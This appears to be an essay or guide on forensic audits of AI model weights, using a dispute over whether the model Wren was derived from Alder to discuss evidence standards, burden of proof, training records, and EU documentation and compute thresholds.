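> The auditor excludes the possibility that Wren and Alder started from separate random initialisations, assuming that Alder's training treated hidden units alike. The evidence establishes that the two models share an ancestor or that one descends from the other. The difference between them is consistent with one rank-32 LoRA run, two rank-16 LoRA runs, or full fine-tuning followed by compression. The auditor weakly favours medical questions over code, law and fiction as the main subject of training. On the 200 prompts tested, Wren recommended one brand of painkiller far more often than Alder did. The auditor has no opinion on which model came first.

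The report should include the file hashes, the candidates and controls, the code and random seeds, and any thresholds set in advance, so that another auditor can check the finding. It should also list every test, including those that found nothing, because an auditor who runs 20 tests and reports only the best one will often find something by chance. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) recommends validating methods under the conditions of real cases. For this kind of audit, that means testing them on models whose origin the developers tried to hide.

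### Who has to prove what

An audit can assign the burden of proof claim by claim. Chess composers do this when they allow castling unless it can be proved illegal, but allow en passant only if it can be proved legal. Anyone who alleges copying should have to prove it, because the accusation can do serious harm and copying is usually only one of several possible histories. But a developer that asks people to trust a model because it had no undisclosed training should have to support that claim, since the developer holds the records.

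Under these rules, the weights alone don't prove the accusation against Wren or support the company's claim that it trained Wren from scratch. Because Alder was released first, the burden might reasonably shift to Wren's developer, which could respond with a dated checkpoint from before that release. That decision belongs to the court or licensing body. Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that an expert who calls every alternative impossible is taking over the decision.

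If the accused company doesn't comment, the auditor still has to consider histories in which it is innocent. When a suspect gives no account, the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance is to choose a relevant alternative, state that the suspect didn't provide it, and offer to revisit the evaluation later. The Regulator also warns that using the mere negation of the accusation as the alternative can exaggerate the strength of the evidence. Row matching is overwhelming evidence that Wren came from Alder if the only alternative is that the models are unrelated, but its likelihood ratio is about 1 if the alternative is that both came from an unreleased parent.

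### Records that would replace inference

An intermediate checkpoint from either company could show whether Wren or Alder came first, if its date is reliable. Checkpoints saved between training stages would also let an auditor isolate the weight changes from each stage, which would reveal a reinforcement-learning stage that a larger supervised stage otherwise hides.

The optimiser's saved state contains averages of recent gradients and usually the number of training steps. The step count would help an auditor distinguish a small dataset repeated many times from a larger one used once. The gradient averages could help the auditor test a claim about the last batches of data, though they retain little information about earlier ones.

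A signed training log shows who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature doesn't prove that the log is true, because a developer could sign a forged proof-of-learning log. Publishing hashes of the data and checkpoints as training proceeds would be stronger evidence, because any data or checkpoints the developer replaced later wouldn't match the published hashes. The data could stay private until an auditor needed to inspect them.

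European law requires documentation for only a few modified models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Even then, the documentation has to cover only the changes and the new training data. The Commission has been able to evaluate models and to fine providers since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

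Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* also gives fallback thresholds. For a model below the highest-impact category, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations. An 8-billion-parameter model would reach this after about 700 billion tokens of further training, at roughly six operations per weight per token. A LoRA run like the one that may have produced Wren would normally use a tiny fraction of that. But if Composer 2's base accounted for only a quarter of the total compute, as the Cursor executive said, the later training used three times as much compute as the base, or nine times the one-third threshold.
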